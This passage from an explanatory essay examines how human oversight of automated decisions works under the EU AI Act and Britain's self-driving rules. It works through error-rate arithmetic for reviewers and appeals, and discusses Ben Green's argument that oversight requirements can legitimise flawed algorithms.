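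The lender must assign trained people with the power to overrule the system. If they check a random 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions, their sample will contain about 10 of the 100 errors. Reading all 10,000 at five minutes each would take 833 hours, and 99% of the decisions they read would be good. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it will be right 99% of the time, so the lender can't judge its reviewers by their accuracy.

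If human oversight fails to catch a wrong refusal, the error does not by itself breach Article 14 or 26. The provider and the lender answer to regulators if they set up the oversight badly, and other laws determine whether the applicant gets compensation.

Suppose the system drives a car in Britain and mishandles one motorway merge in every 100. Careful drivers do far better, so the minister should refuse to authorise it. The driver then has to watch the road and remains responsible for the driving.

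But perhaps the tests missed the fault and the minister authorised the car. The user-in-charge is reading a book when the car pulls into an occupied lane. Because the car hasn't detected a problem, it issues no transition demand, and the user keeps their immunity.

| | European lender | British car, not authorised | British car, authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must watch? | Trained staff, as closely as the risk requires | The driver, all the time | Nobody inside the car |
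| Who may look away? | Staff, between the checks the lender has chosen | Nobody | The user-in-charge, until a transition demand |
| Who answers for the failure? | The provider and lender, if they neglected their duties | The driver, for the driving | The self-driving entity, with the insurer paying victims first |

The British rule holds the company that can correct the fault responsible, and the minister can suspend every car of the same type, but neither measure prevents the first crash. If an attentive driver would have caught 60% of these failures, letting drivers look away makes the resulting crashes 2.5 times as common (1 ÷ 0.4). The rule therefore improves safety only if the authorisation process keeps cars that fail this way off the road.

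### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. His argument runs as follows:

1. The policies assume that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
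2. The evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably.
3. The promise of oversight still reassures everyone, so agencies can adopt flawed algorithms that would otherwise look unacceptable.
4. When an algorithm does harm, the person who was supposed to catch the mistake gets the blame, while the agency and the vendor avoid it.

*State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision, illustrates the third step. The court let judges consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, even though the company kept its method secret, partly because judges were free to disagree with the score. That reasoning works only if judges can tell when the score is wrong. The fourth step resembles Elish's moral crumple zone.

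The second step is too strong as a general rule, since measured detection rates range from 14% for dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment to 70% for cancers in a working clinic. But this variation supports Green's remedy, because an agency can't know how well its reviewers will do until it measures their performance.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. First, an agency must justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. Second, the public must be able to review that justification, and the agency can't adopt the algorithm without democratic approval.

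A benefits office that decides 50,000 claims a year with the 99% system could run the kind of test Green wants by planting 100 claims with known errors in the year's work. This would raise the error rate only from 1% to 1.2%, so the reviewers would work under nearly normal conditions. If they caught 90 of the 100, their true detection rate would probably be between about 83% and 94%. The office could no longer present them as a safeguard if they caught only 14.

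Officials working without an algorithm also make mistakes. If they get 5% of claims wrong, an office that rejects the 99% accurate system because its reviewers are ineffective will make five times as many errors as the system would. The first stage should therefore compare the combination of algorithm and reviewers with the process it would replace. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, reported that Green remained doubtful about human reviewers that year, pointing out that they often have many cases and little time.

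### What a human check does besides catching errors

Human review also gives people a way to challenge a decision, which lawyers call contestability. For certain fully automated decisions, the EU's data protection law, which Green discusses, lets people explain their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. On this view, a person who has lost a benefit deserves a hearing from someone who can give reasons and change the decision, even if that official rarely finds a mistake.

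Appeals can also reveal errors that routine checks miss. Suppose 50 of the lender's 100 mistakes are wrong refusals, and 30 of those applicants appeal, along with 270 people whom the system refused correctly. One appeal in ten then involves an error, compared with one in 100 of all decisions. Applicants can also supply facts that the system lacks, such as that an unpaid debt belongs to somebody with the same name. A reviewer who reads the 300 appeals, each with a specific complaint to check, could correct up to 30 errors without reading the other 9,700 files.

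The AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system listed in the Act makes or assists decisions about them. The logs the Act requires may also help a reviewer reconstruct what happened.

However, appeals would miss the other 70 mistakes in the example. Twenty wrongly refused applicants didn't complain, perhaps because they lacked the time or assumed the computer was right. The 50 people who got loans by mistake had no reason to complain. Appeals also can't undo physical harm, such as an injury to someone hit by a car.

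The argument from accountability has a similar limit, because a named official can explain and correct a decision only with enough time and authority. An official who lacks these mainly protects the institution, as Green fears. A law can also establish accountability without requiring anyone to watch, as the British Act does by naming a company in advance and making it answer for the failure. Contestability and accountability are therefore good reasons to employ people who can hear appeals and reverse decisions, but poor reasons to pay someone to approve all 10,000.
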